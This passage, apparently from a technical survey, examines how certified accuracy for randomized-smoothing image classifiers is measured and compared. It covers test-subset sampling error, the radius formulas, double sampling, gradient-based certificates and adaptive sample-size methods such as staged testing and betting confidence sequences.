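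The union bound covers the whole curve without adjustment because it guarantees that, for every image, L is no higher than the true probability it estimates, and this condition doesn't involve r. The binomial argument also covers the whole curve. A certificate can be false at some radius only if L is too high, and the probability that L is too high for more than four images is at most about 0.0002. Subtracting four images, or 0.8 points, from the entire curve therefore gives a lower bound at every radius simultaneously. If a paper also picks the best σ for each radius, the bound has to cover the curves for every σ it considered.

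### The 500 images as a sample

All of these bounds describe 500 particular photographs. As an estimate for ImageNet images in general, the score has a standard error of √(0.49 × 0.51/500), or 2.2 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval of about 44.5% to 53.5%. At the 99.9% confidence used for Theorem 6, the lower bound is about 42% instead of 48%.

This error is much larger than the one Theorem 6 corrects. The calculation treats the images as a random sample, and taking every hundredth image is nearly equivalent unless the file order is related to the images' difficulty.

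Certifying more images would reduce the standard error, but at 110 seconds per image, the 500 already took about 15 hours of computing. Reducing the standard error to one percentage point would require about 2,500 images and three days, and certifying the full validation set of 50,000 would take about two months. Two certifiers run on the same images share most of this error, so the difference between their scores can be more precise than either score.

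### A subset that was harder than the full test set

*Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (ARS; Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) provides a worked example of this error. ARS uses one noisy copy of each image to predict which pixels matter, masks the rest, and then classifies the image with the help of a second copy that needs less noise. Certifying one CIFAR-10 image took about 26 seconds, compared with 12 for ordinary smoothing, and the main CIFAR-10 experiments used only 200 test images.

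Their scores for ordinary smoothing came out lower than the published ones, so they looked for the reason. They found that the code released by Cohen and colleagues certifies 500 CIFAR-10 images, although the paper gives the full test set of 10,000. They then trained networks in three ways: with the original settings for ordinary smoothing, with settings they had tuned themselves (chiefly a different optimizer, AdamW), and with ARS. They certified each network on 200, 500 and 10,000 images. The scores are percentages at radius 0, averaged over three training runs:

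| σ | Images | Original settings | Tuned settings | ARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 200 | 77.2 | 79.0 | 78.5 |
| | 500 | 79.6 | 82.1 | 82.3 |
| | 10,000 | 80.3 | 82.7 | 83.4 |
| 0.25 | 200 | 70.7 | 70.6 | 72.6 |
| | 500 | 72.4 | 75.6 | 75.9 |
| | 10,000 | 73.7 | 77.2 | 77.7 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 62.0 | 63.6 | 64.0 |
| | 500 | 63.1 | 65.2 | 65.9 |
| | 10,000 | 64.3 | 66.1 | 67.9 |
| 1.0 | 200 | 45.0 | 48.0 | 49.3 |
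| | 500 | 45.9 | 49.1 | 50.5 |
| | 10,000 | 46.8 | 50.0 | 51.5 |

Lyu and colleagues say the 200-image scores are about two points too low, which is the average gap between those scores and the 500-image scores. The average gap between the 200-image scores and the full-test-set scores is 3.4 points, with individual gaps ranging from 1.8 to 6.6.

Gaps of this size are mostly due to chance, since the standard error with 200 images is about three points. The 200-image scores are lower in all twelve comparisons because every network was tested on the same images, so the twelve results are not independent evidence. For the same reason, averaging over training runs doesn't remove the error, and the spread between runs doesn't measure it. For example, with the tuned settings at σ = 0.25, the 200-image score is 70.6% with a standard deviation of 1.0 between runs, while the full test set gives 77.2%.

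The choice of subset can also change which method ranks higher. At σ = 0.12, ordinary smoothing with tuned training settings beats ARS on 200 images but loses to it on the full test set of 10,000. On the full set, the tuned settings add 1.8 to 3.5 points to ordinary smoothing and ARS adds a further 0.5 to 1.8, so most of ARS's gain over the original recipe comes from the training settings.

Lyu and colleagues set α to 0.05 for these experiments, and at that level the correction for false certificates is no longer negligible. With ρ = 0.001, Theorem 6 gives a lower bound of 55% for a score of 64% on 200 images. The true loss is probably far smaller than the bound allows.

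The published CIFAR-10 scores of 83%, 77%, 66% and 47% probably describe the full test set rather than 500 images. Lyu and colleagues describe their own 500-image scores with the original settings as very close to the published ones, but their full-test-set scores are closer at all four noise levels. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) certified networks that Cohen and colleagues had trained, and got 83.1%, 76.6% and 65.8% at the three lower noise levels, which match the published figures after rounding. The 83.1% cannot come from 500 images, because every score from 500 images is a multiple of 0.2 points. The 500 in the released code may just be a convenient default.

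### New noise and new training runs

A score can also change when someone repeats the experiment on the same test images. Súkeník and colleagues separated two causes of such changes. They were studying smoothing in which σ varies slightly from image to image, and wanted to know whether the small differences between their method and the standard one were real.

To measure the effect of new noise, they trained one CIFAR-10 network with σ around 0.5 and certified it seven times. They found the seven curves practically indistinguishable and concluded that there was no need to repeat an evaluation. They give no numbers, but a rough calculation for the ImageNet classifier shows why the effect is small. New noise can change the outcome only for images whose radius is within a few thousandths of r. With 500 images and 100,000 copies of each, the score at radius 0.5 should have a standard deviation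 of about 0.1 points. In most repetitions, the outcome changes for at most one image.

Retraining has a larger effect. Across nine networks trained with identical settings at each noise level, the standard deviation of the certified accuracy at radius 0 was 0.61 points at σ = 0.12, 0.40 at σ = 0.25 and 1.86 at σ = 0.50. The accuracy curves were closer together at large radii. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which these classifiers are about 99% accurate, eight runs per noise level gave standard deviations of around 0.04 points.

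A standard deviation estimated from nine runs is accurate only to within a factor of about two, so the difference between 0.61 and 0.40 may be chance, but the jump to 1.86 is too large to be chance. The networks were trained in the ordinary way, with one noise level for all images, so the results should carry over reasonably well to standard smoothing. But the size of the effect depends on the training recipe. On the full CIFAR-10 test set, Lyu and colleagues found standard deviations over three runs of up to 2.6 points with the original settings and at most 0.6 with their tuned ones.

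Variation of this size makes small improvements hard to establish. Súkeník and colleagues calculate that estimating a method's average accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 points would take 16 training runs at σ = 0.25 and roughly 400 at σ = 0.50. They averaged eight runs and treated most of the accuracy differences they found as statistically insignificant. Retraining variation matters when a paper presents a higher score as evidence that its training method is better, but not to someone who only wants to use one particular trained network.

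### What a paper has to report

Readers can interpret a certified accuracy only if the paper says how many test images were used and how they were chosen. They need the number to calculate the standard error and the selection rule to test another classifier on the same images. The paper also has to give α and the number of noisy copies, which determine how many certificates may be false and where the curve must drop to zero. It has to state σ for every score and, if σ differs between radii, explain how it was chosen.

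The radius needs a unit as well as a norm. Many networks take images whose colour values have been shifted and rescaled, and rescaling changes the radius's numerical value. In one comparison, Cohen and colleagues followed a rival method's convention and divided all colour values by 0.225, so a radius of 1.0 on that scale is 0.225 on the original one. They warn that the CIFAR-10 radii in such comparisons cannot be compared with those in the rest of their paper.

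A paper that makes a claim about a training method should also report how many networks were trained and how much their scores varied. This is the main information missing from the 49% on ImageNet, which comes from a single network that took three days to train on four GPUs.

The most useful addition would be a file listing, for each test image, the true label, the guessed label and the number of votes. Anyone could then recompute the score at another radius or with a smaller α without running the network again.

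## Changing only the certificate on the same networks

The cleanest way to compare certification methods is to keep the network, the noise, the test images and the votes fixed. Any difference between the scores then comes from the step that turns votes into a radius. Cohen and colleagues did this with their ImageNet network for σ = 0.25. They calculated its certified accuracy with their own radius formula, with the one Lecuyer and colleagues derived from differential privacy, and with the one Li, Wang and colleagues derived from Rényi divergence.

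### Three radius formulas for the same votes

All three formulas need only a lower bound on p_A and an upper bound on p_B, so they can use the same vote counts.

The privacy formula starts from a limit on how much the vote can shift. When the noise moves from x to x + δ, the probability of any label changes by at most a factor e^β plus a small constant, which grows with the length of δ. Solving for the length at which class B could catch up with class A gives

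R = max over β of σβ / √(2 ln[1.25(1 + e^β) / (p_A − e^(2β) p_B)])

where β runs from 0 to 1 or to ½ ln(p_A/p_B), whichever is smaller.

The Rényi formula uses the divergence between the two noise clouds, which for order λ is λ‖δ‖²/(2σ²). Running the copies through f cannot increase it, and changing the winning label requires a certain minimum. Setting the two equal gives

R = max over λ > 0 of σ√(−(2/λ) ln[1 − p_A − p_B + 2(½(p_A^(1−λ) + p_B^(1−λ)))^(1/(1−λ))])

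(Cohen and colleagues print the outer exponent as 1 − λ. That must be a slip, because an exact tie between two labels would then get an infinite radius.)

The third formula is the Neyman–Pearson certificate, R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). With p_B = 1 − p_A, the three give these radii:

| Formula | p_A = 0.80 | p_A = 0.99 | As p_A approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.24σ | 0.55σ | 0.57σ |
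| Rényi | 0.67σ | 1.91σ | no limit |
| Neyman–Pearson | 0.84σ | 2.33σ | no limit |

For the network with σ = 0.25, an image with a bound of 0.99 gets a radius of 0.14, 0.48 or 0.58, depending on the formula. Only the Neyman–Pearson formula certifies it at radius 0.5. At this noise level, the privacy formula's radius stays below 0.143 because β cannot exceed 1, so its score at radius 0.5 is zero for any network.

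The Neyman–Pearson score is the highest, and no statistical test is needed to show it. Its radius is the largest that these two probabilities justify, so every image that qualifies under an older formula also qualifies under this one, whatever the network and the test set. All three radii are valid whenever the bounds on p_A and p_B are correct, so the same α covers them all and the higher score doesn't come from a greater risk of error.

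The size of the gain depends on the network and the images. At radius 0.5, the Neyman–Pearson formula requires a bound of 0.977, while the Rényi formula requires 0.9925. The difference between the two scores is the share of images that are correctly labelled and have a bound between those values.

### Counting the images that only one method certifies

Most comparisons have no such theorem, so it matters which images each method certifies. Suppose an old certifier succeeds on 200 of 500 images (40.0%) and a new one on 212 (42.4%). If the two scores came from separate random samples of images, their difference of 2.4 points would have a standard error of 3.1 points, too large to distinguish the difference from noise.

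But both certifiers ran on the same images, so only the images on which they disagree can show which one is better. Suppose the 212 include all 200. Then the certifiers disagree on 12 images, and the new one succeeds on all of them. Twelve tosses of a fair coin would all land the same way about once in 2,000 attempts. The estimated gain is still 2.4 points, but its standard error is now only 0.7 points.

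Suppose instead that the certifiers share only 150 successes. Then the new one alone succeeds on 62 images, and the old one alone succeeds on 50. A fair coin would split 112 tosses at least this unevenly about 30% of the time, so the same two totals would be weak evidence of an improvement.

Two percentages in a table can't distinguish these cases. A reader needs the result for each image, or at least the number of images that each method certifies and the other doesn't. The test still accounts only for variation from the choice of images, not from retraining, which matters if the two certifiers ran on different networks.

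### Double sampling adds a second probability

To certify a larger radius, *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gathers more information about f by querying it under a second kind of noise. This noise is used only to compute the certificate and doesn't change the smoothed classifier g, so the certificates computed with and without it describe the same g.

The earlier one-dimensional classifier, which returns −1 between −0.613 and 0.613 and +1 everywhere else, shows why this can help. At 0 with σ = 1, the Neyman–Pearson certificate gives it a radius of only 0.1, because a classifier with a single boundary at that distance could also have p_A = 0.54.

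With σ = 0.5, the same classifier gives +1 only 22% of the votes, because the narrower noise falls mostly inside the island of −1. A single boundary at distance 0.1 would give 58%, so the classifier cannot have one. The 22% is the lowest share that any classifier with p_A = 0.54 could have under the narrower noise, and only this classifier reaches it. The two exact probabilities are therefore enough to identify f and prove that the radius is infinite.

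Li, Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any two-class network, a second noise distribution that covers exactly the region where f returns one of the classes gives the true robust radius. Nobody can construct that distribution for a real network, so the researchers use simpler ones and accept a smaller gain.

For a given perturbation δ, their method looks for the classifier that does worst at x + δ among all those that fit both measurements. Let h(ε) be 1 if the classifier labels x + ε correctly and 0 if it doesn't, with values in between allowed. Let P be the first noise, Q the second, and q_A the probability of the correct label under Q. The problem is

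minimize E_P[h(ε + δ)]

subject to E_P[h(ε)] = p_A, E_Q[h(ε)] = q_A and 0 ≤ h ≤ 1

If the minimum is above one half, g keeps its label at x + δ. The worst classifier labels a point z correctly exactly when

p(z − δ) < λ₁p(z) + λ₂q(z)

where p and q are the densities of the two noises, and λ₁ and λ₂ are numbers chosen to match p_A and q_A. Without the second measurement, λ₂ is zero and the rule becomes the density-ratio rule behind the Neyman–Pearson certificate. Both noises are the same in every direction, so only the length of δ matters, and a search over lengths finds the largest safe radius.

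With exact probabilities, this radius is at least as large as the Neyman–Pearson radius. The second measurement only removes candidates from the search for the worst classifier, so the minimum can't fall.

### What the second measurement costs

Both probabilities are estimated from samples, so with a fixed total, estimating the second leaves fewer samples for the first. Li, Zhang and colleagues kept the usual total of 100,000 samples and α = 0.001. The Neyman–Pearson baseline uses all the samples and the full α to estimate p_A. Double sampling uses 50,000 samples and α/2 for p_A, and the same for q_A. By the union bound, the chance that at least one interval is wrong is then at most α.

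The certificate must hold for every pair of probabilities inside the two intervals. If the interval for q_A includes the value produced by the Neyman–Pearson worst case, the second measurement can't exclude that case. The image then gets the ordinary radius, computed from a weaker bound on p_A.

With standard Gaussian noise, the loss from halving the copies and α is usually small. If 99% of the copies get the correct label and σ = 0.5, the ordinary radius falls from 1.145 to about 1.136. The loss is larger when every copy agrees, because the limit then drops from 3.81σ to 3.61σ. On ImageNet, Li, Zhang and colleagues therefore skip the second noise for images whose first 50,000 copies all agree, and draw the remaining copies from the first noise. They left this exception out on CIFAR-10 for lack of time.

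At σ = 0.5, the optimization adds only 3 to 11 seconds per image, depending on the dataset, while drawing the samples on ImageNet takes about 200 seconds.

### A noise with more varied lengths

Double sampling works poorly with standard Gaussian noise because in high dimensions nearly all noise vectors have almost the same length. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the noise length averages about 27.7 at σ = 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.35, and about 22.2 at σ = 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Adding a second Gaussian with σ = 0.4 would therefore test f at distances from x that the first, with σ = 0.5, almost never reaches. The result would put almost no restriction on f at the distances the first usually samples.

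Li, Zhang and colleagues instead use a generalized Gaussian, with density proportional to

‖ε‖^(−2k) exp(−‖ε‖²/(2σ′²)), where σ′ = σ√(d/(d − 2k))

Here d is the number of input values, and k controls how much the lengths vary. The scaling of σ′ keeps the average squared length the same as for standard noise. On CIFAR-10, k is 1,530, just below its upper limit of d/2 = 1,536. At σ = 0.5, the length then averages about 27, with a standard deviation of 5.6. The second noise has the same distribution but with σ = 0.4, and the two now overlap widely.

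They also have a theoretical reason for this choice. Suppose f correctly labels practically all copies with noise up to some length, and a fixed share of the noise is shorter than that. For large enough input dimension d, double sampling with the generalized noise then certifies a radius of at least 0.02σ√d, which would be 7.8σ for an ImageNet image. They prove that no certificate can achieve this √d growth under standard Gaussian noise. But the result assumes exact probabilities, and in their simulations sampling error removes most of the growth.

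### The CIFAR-10 scores

Li, Zhang and colleagues trained networks on generalized noise and applied both certificates to each network, using 1,000 test images. With ordinary noise training, the scores in percent were:

| σ | Certificate | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Neyman–Pearson | 56.1 | 35.7 | 13.4 | – | – | – |
| | Double sampling | 57.4 | 39.4 | 17.3 | – | – | – |
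| 0.50 | Neyman–Pearson | 53.7 | 41.3 | 27.7 | 17.1 | 9.1 | 2.8 |
| | Double sampling | 54.1 | 42.7 | 30.6 | 20.3 | 12.6 | 4.0 |
| 1.00 | Neyman–Pearson | 40.2 | 32.6 | 24.7 | 18.9 | 14.9 | 10.2 |
| | Double sampling | 40.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 20.6 | 16.1 | 12.5 |

They also tested two more elaborate training recipes, Consistency and SmoothMix. Across all three recipes and all radii up to 3.0, they report 63 pairs of CIFAR-10 scores. Double sampling scores higher in 59 pairs, by up to 4.3 points, equal in two, and lower in two, by 0.1 points (one image) each. So with a finite number of copies, double sampling can score lower, but it does so rarely and by very little.

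Many of these gains would be within sampling error if the scores came from separate samples. At σ = 0.5 and radius 0.5, for example, the certificates succeed on 413 and 427 images, and a difference of 14 is well within the error for independent samples of 1,000. The 63 pairs also aren't independent tests, because they reuse the same images. But since both certificates use the same networks and images, counting the images that only one of them covers would show whether a gain is more than noise. Li, Zhang and colleagues have published their experiment data, which should make that count possible.

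Even when certificates are compared on the same network, the size of the gain depends on the network. In one ImageNet experiment, a network that other researchers had trained on standard Gaussian noise was smoothed with generalized noise, and double sampling roughly doubled the certified radii. The gains were much smaller on networks trained on generalized noise, which had higher certified accuracy to begin with. The first experiment alone would therefore give an inflated estimate of how much the certificate adds to a well-trained classifier.

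### A reproduction that mixes old and new networks

Gupta, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *[Re] Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, retrained the CIFAR-10 networks three times and concluded that the results largely hold up. In their main table, the double-sampling rows come from the retrained networks, but the Neyman–Pearson rows exactly match the figures in the original paper, so the table doesn't compare the two certificates on the same networks.

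This changes the apparent effect of the certificate in both directions. At σ = 0.5 with ordinary noise training, double sampling scores 40.6% at radius 0.5 in this table and the baseline scores 41.3%, so the new certificate seems worse. At σ = 0.25, it seems 3.4 points worse at radius 0.25 with SmoothMix and 4.5 points better at radius 0.75 with Consistency training. In the Consistency case, the original paper found a gain of 3.1 points on a shared network.

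Gupta and colleagues say their scores are within 1.7% of the published ones, but some differences in the table are larger. Their SmoothMix score at σ = 0.25 and radius 0.25 is 60.5%, compared with 64.7% in the original. Differences of this size between training runs can easily hide or exaggerate the effect of a certificate.

A later table in the same paper appears to contain a rerun of the baseline. Its Neyman–Pearson scores differ from the original ones, and its double-sampling scores equal the averages over the three retrained networks. Gupta and colleagues don't say whether the baseline scores average the same three networks. They also tested both certificates under standard Gaussian noise, on networks trained with that noise. For σ = 0.5 and ordinary noise training, the four rows are:

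| Noise | Certificate | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized | Neyman–Pearson | 50.7 | 38.8 | 26.8 | 16.4 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| Generalized | Double sampling | 52.8 | 40.6 | 29.6 | 20.2 | 12.0 | 4.7 |
| Standard | Neyman–Pearson | 51.2 | 41.2 | 31.5 | 20.8 | 13.3 | 8.8 |
| Standard | Double sampling | 51.0 | 41.1 | 31.4 | 20.4 | 13.2 | 8.5 |

With the rerun baseline, the apparent loss at radius 0.5 under generalized noise becomes a gain of 1.8 points. Gupta and colleagues report the same comparison for eight other combinations of training recipe and starting network, some of which began with adversarial training. Across all nine combinations and six radii, double sampling under generalized noise gives higher certified accuracy in 52 of 54 comparisons, equal accuracy in one and lower accuracy in one.

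Under standard noise, double sampling does not give higher certified accuracy in any of the 54 pairs. Its losses are mostly a few tenths of a point, and in eight of the nine combinations the largest loss is at radius 1.5. This fits the explanation that the second noise adds no useful information and only takes away samples. Halving the samples matters most at radius 1.5, which is 3σ here, because certifying that radius requires a p_A very close to 1.

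### Which noise the baseline should use

In the same table, the plain Neyman–Pearson certificate with standard noise scores higher than double sampling with generalized noise from radius 0.5 upward. It also scores higher than the double-sampling results in the original paper, but only from radius 0.75. Double sampling improves the certificate, but it needs a noise under which the baseline does worse.

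There is a good case for giving both certificates the same noise, because they then describe the same smoothed classifier g, and the difference between their scores measures only the effect of the certificate. Changing the noise also changes the network, its training and g. Li, Zhang and colleagues say that every existing training method was designed for the Neyman–Pearson certificate. Training designed for double sampling might make generalized noise the better choice, and a researcher looking for such a method needs to know how much the certificate contributes.

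The reason to let the baseline use its own best noise is that someone who wants a robust classifier can choose the noise, training and certificate together, and will compare the best available combinations. Otherwise, a new method can look better simply because the old one was tested under unfavourable conditions. At radius 1.5, switching from standard to generalized noise lowers the baseline's certified accuracy from 8.8% to 2.7%, and double sampling raises it to only 4.7%. Reporting only the last two figures would show a large relative improvement, although 4.7% is about half of what the older method achieves with standard noise.

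The evidence that standard noise does better is much stronger at radius 1.5 than at radii 0.5 and 1.0. At the two smaller radii, its advantage is only 0.6 points, which is too small to establish when retraining alone can change scores by more than a point. At radius 1.5, standard noise with the Neyman–Pearson certificate leads in all nine combinations, by 3.8 to 5.3 points. It also has the larger average certified radius in all nine, counting images with a wrong label or no certificate as zero. These results are all for CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, so they may not hold for other datasets or noise levels.

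Li, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that standard noise with strong training and the Neyman–Pearson certificate gives similar or slightly higher scores than generalized noise with double sampling. But their main results table doesn't include the standard-noise combination.

The right baseline depends on the claim. The shared-noise comparison supports the claim that double sampling proves stronger guarantees for classifiers smoothed with generalized noise. It can't show that double sampling produces more robust classifiers, and the evidence so far suggests that double sampling doesn't. A paper that proposes a certificate together with a new noise should report both comparisons.

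### Adding the gradient instead

A different kind of extra information, the gradient of the smoothed probability, works with standard Gaussian noise. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) use it in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*. The gradient describes how quickly p_A changes as x moves. They call it first-order information because one could also use second and higher derivatives. In principle, all the derivatives at x together determine the smoothed probabilities everywhere.

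The gradient helps because the Neyman–Pearson worst case, a half-space, has the steepest gradient possible for its p_A. If the measured gradient is less steep, f can't be a half-space. The worst remaining classifier returns the correct label in a slab between two parallel boundaries, one nearer to x than the other. Let w₁ be the distance to the near boundary and w₂ the distance to the far one, both in units of σ. They follow from the two measurements:

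Φ(w₁) − Φ(−w₂) = p_A

φ(w₁) − φ(w₂) = σ‖∇p_A‖

where φ is the standard normal density. The certified radius is the distance that x has to move towards the near boundary before the slab's share of the noisy copies falls to one half.

At p_A = 0.80, the half-space gives a radius of 0.84σ. If the gradient is half as steep as the half-space's, the radius rises to 1.01σ. If the gradient is zero, the boundaries are equally far away and the radius is 1.27σ. At p_A = 0.99, even a gradient of zero raises the radius only from 2.33σ to 2.58σ, so the relative gain is smallest for images with the largest certificates.

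Estimating the whole gradient would take about 10 billion copies per image on CIFAR-10 and nearly a trillion on ImageNet. The ℓ2 certificate needs only the gradient's length, and Mohapatra and colleagues found a way to bound that with fewer copies. They still used 200,000 per image on CIFAR-10 and 1.25 million on ImageNet.

Their comparison is fair in the relevant respects because they reused the networks that Cohen and colleagues had trained and gave both certificates the same α and number of copies. The gain in ℓ2 certified accuracy was marginal, because the gradient enlarges the certified region most in directions where p_A rises, but an ℓ2 radius has to hold in the worst direction. Gains were larger for other threat models, such as changes to the red channel only.

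Comparing higher-order certification with double sampling is much harder. Li, Zhang and colleagues give three reasons: higher-order certification supports only standard noise, its experiments used far more copies, and its code was not available to them. They settled for comparing its published curves with their own, and concluded that double sampling, with only 100,000 copies, improves visibly more on the Neyman–Pearson certificate than higher-order certification does.

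That comparison uses two different baselines. Higher-order certification improved on the Neyman–Pearson certificate under standard noise, while double sampling improved on a baseline that generalized noise had weakened. Under standard noise, higher-order certification gained slightly and double sampling lost slightly. But the higher-order experiments used at least twice as many copies, so even these results don't show which certificate would do better with the same number. A fair test would run both on the same networks and images, with 100,000 copies each, and count the images that only one of them certifies.

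## Certifiers that use different numbers of samples

Two certifiers with the same radius formula can give the same network different scores just because one draws more noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues projected the size of this effect for their ImageNet network with σ = 0.25. They recalculated the scores for larger and smaller samples, assuming that each image's vote shares would stay the same as with 100,000 copies.

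To qualify at radius 0.5, an image needs 97.9% of the votes with 100,000 copies, 98.2% with 10,000 and 99.1% with 1,000. With 100 copies, even a unanimous vote gives a radius of only 0.375. A rough calculation from the average slope of this network's curve gives a score of 49% with 100,000 copies, 48% with 10,000, 46% with 1,000 and zero with 100. The loss from using fewer copies is greater at larger radii, and at 0.75 a certifier with 1,000 copies scores zero.

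The failure probability α matters much less than the number of copies n, as Cohen and colleagues also found. The margin between the observed share and L is roughly proportional to √(ln(1/α)/n), so cutting α from 0.001 to 0.0001 widens the margin about as much as drawing 25% fewer copies.

### Why a certifier may not try again

Suppose an image's p_A is just below the value needed for radius r. One run of the certifier then gives it a false certificate with probability close to 0.001. If someone runs it ten times with fresh copies and keeps the best result, the probability of a false certificate rises to 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%, and after 693 runs it exceeds one half.

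Raising α also weakens the guarantee for the whole test set. For the approximate certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet, raising α from 0.001 to 0.01 lowers the bound from Theorem 6 by 1.7 points.

Adding new copies to the old ones doesn't solve the problem if the certifier recalculates L each time with the same α. Successive checks are correlated, so the risk grows more slowly, but it still grows. If sampling never stops, L will eventually exceed the true p_A with probability 1.

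Stopping early to abstain cannot produce a false certificate. At worst, the certifier misses an image it could have certified. Voráček argues that the standard procedure wastes most of its copies on easy decisions. For example, 1,000 copies are enough to tell a true probability of 0.5 from one of 0.4 with an error rate of about two in a billion.

### Splitting α over planned stages

Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, used ensembles, which average the outputs of several networks. Since every noisy copy has to go through several networks, they needed a certifier that used fewer copies. Theirs works in stages for a radius r chosen in advance. With the settings that Voráček describes, the steps are:

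1. Plan four sample sizes: 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000.
2. At each stage, compute L with failure probability α/4.
3. If L is at least Φ(r/σ), certify the image at radius r and stop. Otherwise go on to the next stage.
4. If the last stage also fails, abstain.

By the union bound, the probability that any of the four values of L is too high is at most α, whether a stage draws fresh copies or adds to the earlier ones.

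Splitting α raises the required vote count only slightly. At σ = 0.25 and r = 0.5, the second stage requires 993 of 1,000 votes, compared with 991 at the full α. An image with p_A = 0.999 nearly always passes that test, so it needs about a hundredth of the usual number of copies. Horváth and colleagues report average savings of up to 55-fold.

Voráček calls the method a heuristic, criticizing its efficiency rather than its validity. The certifier must abstain on any image that needs more than the largest planned sample, and splitting α evenly makes the early stages stricter than necessary.

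### Bounds that hold at every sample size

A confidence sequence gives a new interval for p_A as copies arrive. With probability at least 1 − α, all of these intervals contain p_A, however many there are. The certifier can therefore check the results at any time and stop as soon as it can decide.

Voráček gives two ways to build one. The first uses the union bound with infinitely many checks. The certifier computes a new interval only when the number of copies reaches a power of two, and the check at 2ᵏ copies gets a failure probability of

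α_k = α/(k(k + 1))

These probabilities add up to α, and the last interval remains valid between checks. Checking after every copy would require the probability assigned to each check to shrink much faster, which would make the intervals wider. With doubling, the width decreases at the best possible rate, up to a constant factor.

The second construction uses imaginary bets. For each candidate value p, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on whether f will give the next copy the guessed label. The gambler stakes a fraction q of the money on "yes" and the rest on "no". A "yes" multiplies the money by q/p, and a "no" multiplies it by (1 − q)/(1 − p). If p is the true probability, the expected factor is

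p · q/p + (1 − p) · (1 − q)/(1 − p) = 1

so the game is fair. Ville's inequality, a result about fair games, limits the probability that the gambler's money ever reaches 1/α units to at most α. The certifier can therefore rule out any p for which the gambler reaches 1,000 units when α = 0.001.

The gambler learns the true probability from the votes and so wins money in the games where p is wrong. After H "yes" votes in t copies, the gambler's estimate q is (H + ½)/(t + 1). Since q doesn't depend on p, the same sequence of bets works for every candidate p, and the values of p that remain always form an interval.

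This flexibility requires more copies when all copies of an image agree. Certifying such an image at 2σ with α = 0.001 takes about 300 copies with a fixed sample size, about 460 with betting, 512 with the union-bound sequence, and 1,000 with the staged method. The fixed certifier needs the fewest only because its sample size happens to suit this image. With 300 copies, it could not certify an image at 2σ if even one copy disagreed.

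### How many copies a decision takes

Voráček compared the three adaptive methods on CIFAR-10 with σ = 1. Each had to decide whether it could certify an image at a given radius. The table shows the average number of copies per image for one network and for a second one trained in the same way:

| Network | Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.25 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Staged | 1,976 | 3,593 | 4,623 |
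| | Union-bound sequence | 635 | 2,557 | 2,670 |
| | Betting | 531 | 2,169 | 2,130 |
| Retrained | Staged | 4,150 | 2,266 | 4,760 |
| | Union-bound sequence | 2,665 | 1,674 | 3,717 |
| | Betting | 2,206 | 1,665 | 3,932 |

All three need far fewer than 100,000 copies. Betting needs fewer copies than the staged method in every column, by a factor of 1.7 to 3.7 on the first network and 1.2 to 1.9 on the second. Retraining alone quadrupled the number of copies that betting needed at radius 0.5. An image needs many copies if its p_A is close to the required value, and the two networks probably differ in how many such images they have. Average sample counts from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers used the same network.

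The reduction in samples comes from testing only whether an image can be certified at one given radius. When Voráček instead required a two-sided interval for p_A no wider than 0.01, the betting method took about 200,000 noisy copies per image, twice the usual number.

Full accuracy curves don't measure how good these methods are, because the methods stop sampling once they have decided whether an image is certified at the chosen radius. Suppose that radius is 2σ and the classifier gives every noisy copy of an image the same label. The betting method stops after about 460 copies with a certified radius barely above 2σ, whereas the standard procedure would continue to 100,000 and return 3.81σ. The betting curve would therefore look much worse beyond 2σ. Voráček calls such a comparison "vacuous". A useful comparison reports certified accuracy at the chosen radius and the number of copies used.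 To get the whole curve, one can continue a confidence sequence to larger radii without using up more α.

### Choosing a sample size for each image

The certifier in *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) still returns a radius but varies the sample size between images. It first draws a pilot sample of 1,000 copies and computes a rough interval for p_A. It then looks up the smallest sample size that should give a radius within, say, 0.05 of the one from 100,000 copies. Images with p_A near 1 get the most copies, because extra copies increase their radii most.

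They compared this with giving every image the same number of copies, using 500 ImageNet images and a network with σ = 1. Both certifiers averaged about 26,000 copies per image and took 250 minutes, compared with 962 minutes for the full 100,000. Their scores in percent were:

| Radius | Varying number of copies | Equal number of copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.6 | 41.0 |
| 0.5 | 36.8 | 37.2 |
| 1.0 | 31.8 | 32.6 |
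| 1.5 | 28.0 | 28.0 |
| 2.0 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| 2.5 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| 3.0 | 17.4 | 16.6 |
| 3.5 | 13.4 | 0.0 |

Chen and colleagues emphasise the average certified radius, which rose from 0.917 to 0.958. Nearly all of that gain comes from images on which the votes are almost unanimous. With 26,000 copies, no radius can exceed 3.46. Varying the sample size raises that limit to about 3.76, which benefits 13.4% of the images. The extra 0.30 for those images accounts for 0.040 of the 0.041 gain in the average. At radii up to 1.0, the new method does slightly worse.

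The procedure is also statistically flawed because the final count includes the pilot copies, which the certifier has already used to choose both the label and the sample size. The count is therefore no longer binomial with a fixed n, and the usual proof of the Clopper–Pearson guarantee doesn't apply. The effect is probably small when the pilot is a small part of the final sample. Drawing fresh copies for the final count would restore the guarantee but require 1,000 extra copies. Voráček points out that a certifier can instead choose the sample size rigorously with a confidence sequence, stopping once the interval is short enough.

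### What a small sample can certify

A simpler way to save time is to accept smaller radii. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, certified the networks that Cohen and colleagues had trained, using between 25 and 10,000 copies per image. They also derived a formula for the average radius with n copies as a fraction of the average radius with unlimited copies:

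1 − 1.64 z/√n

Here z is about 3.29 for α = 0.001. The table compares the formula with their measurements, taking the average radius with 10,000 copies as 100%:

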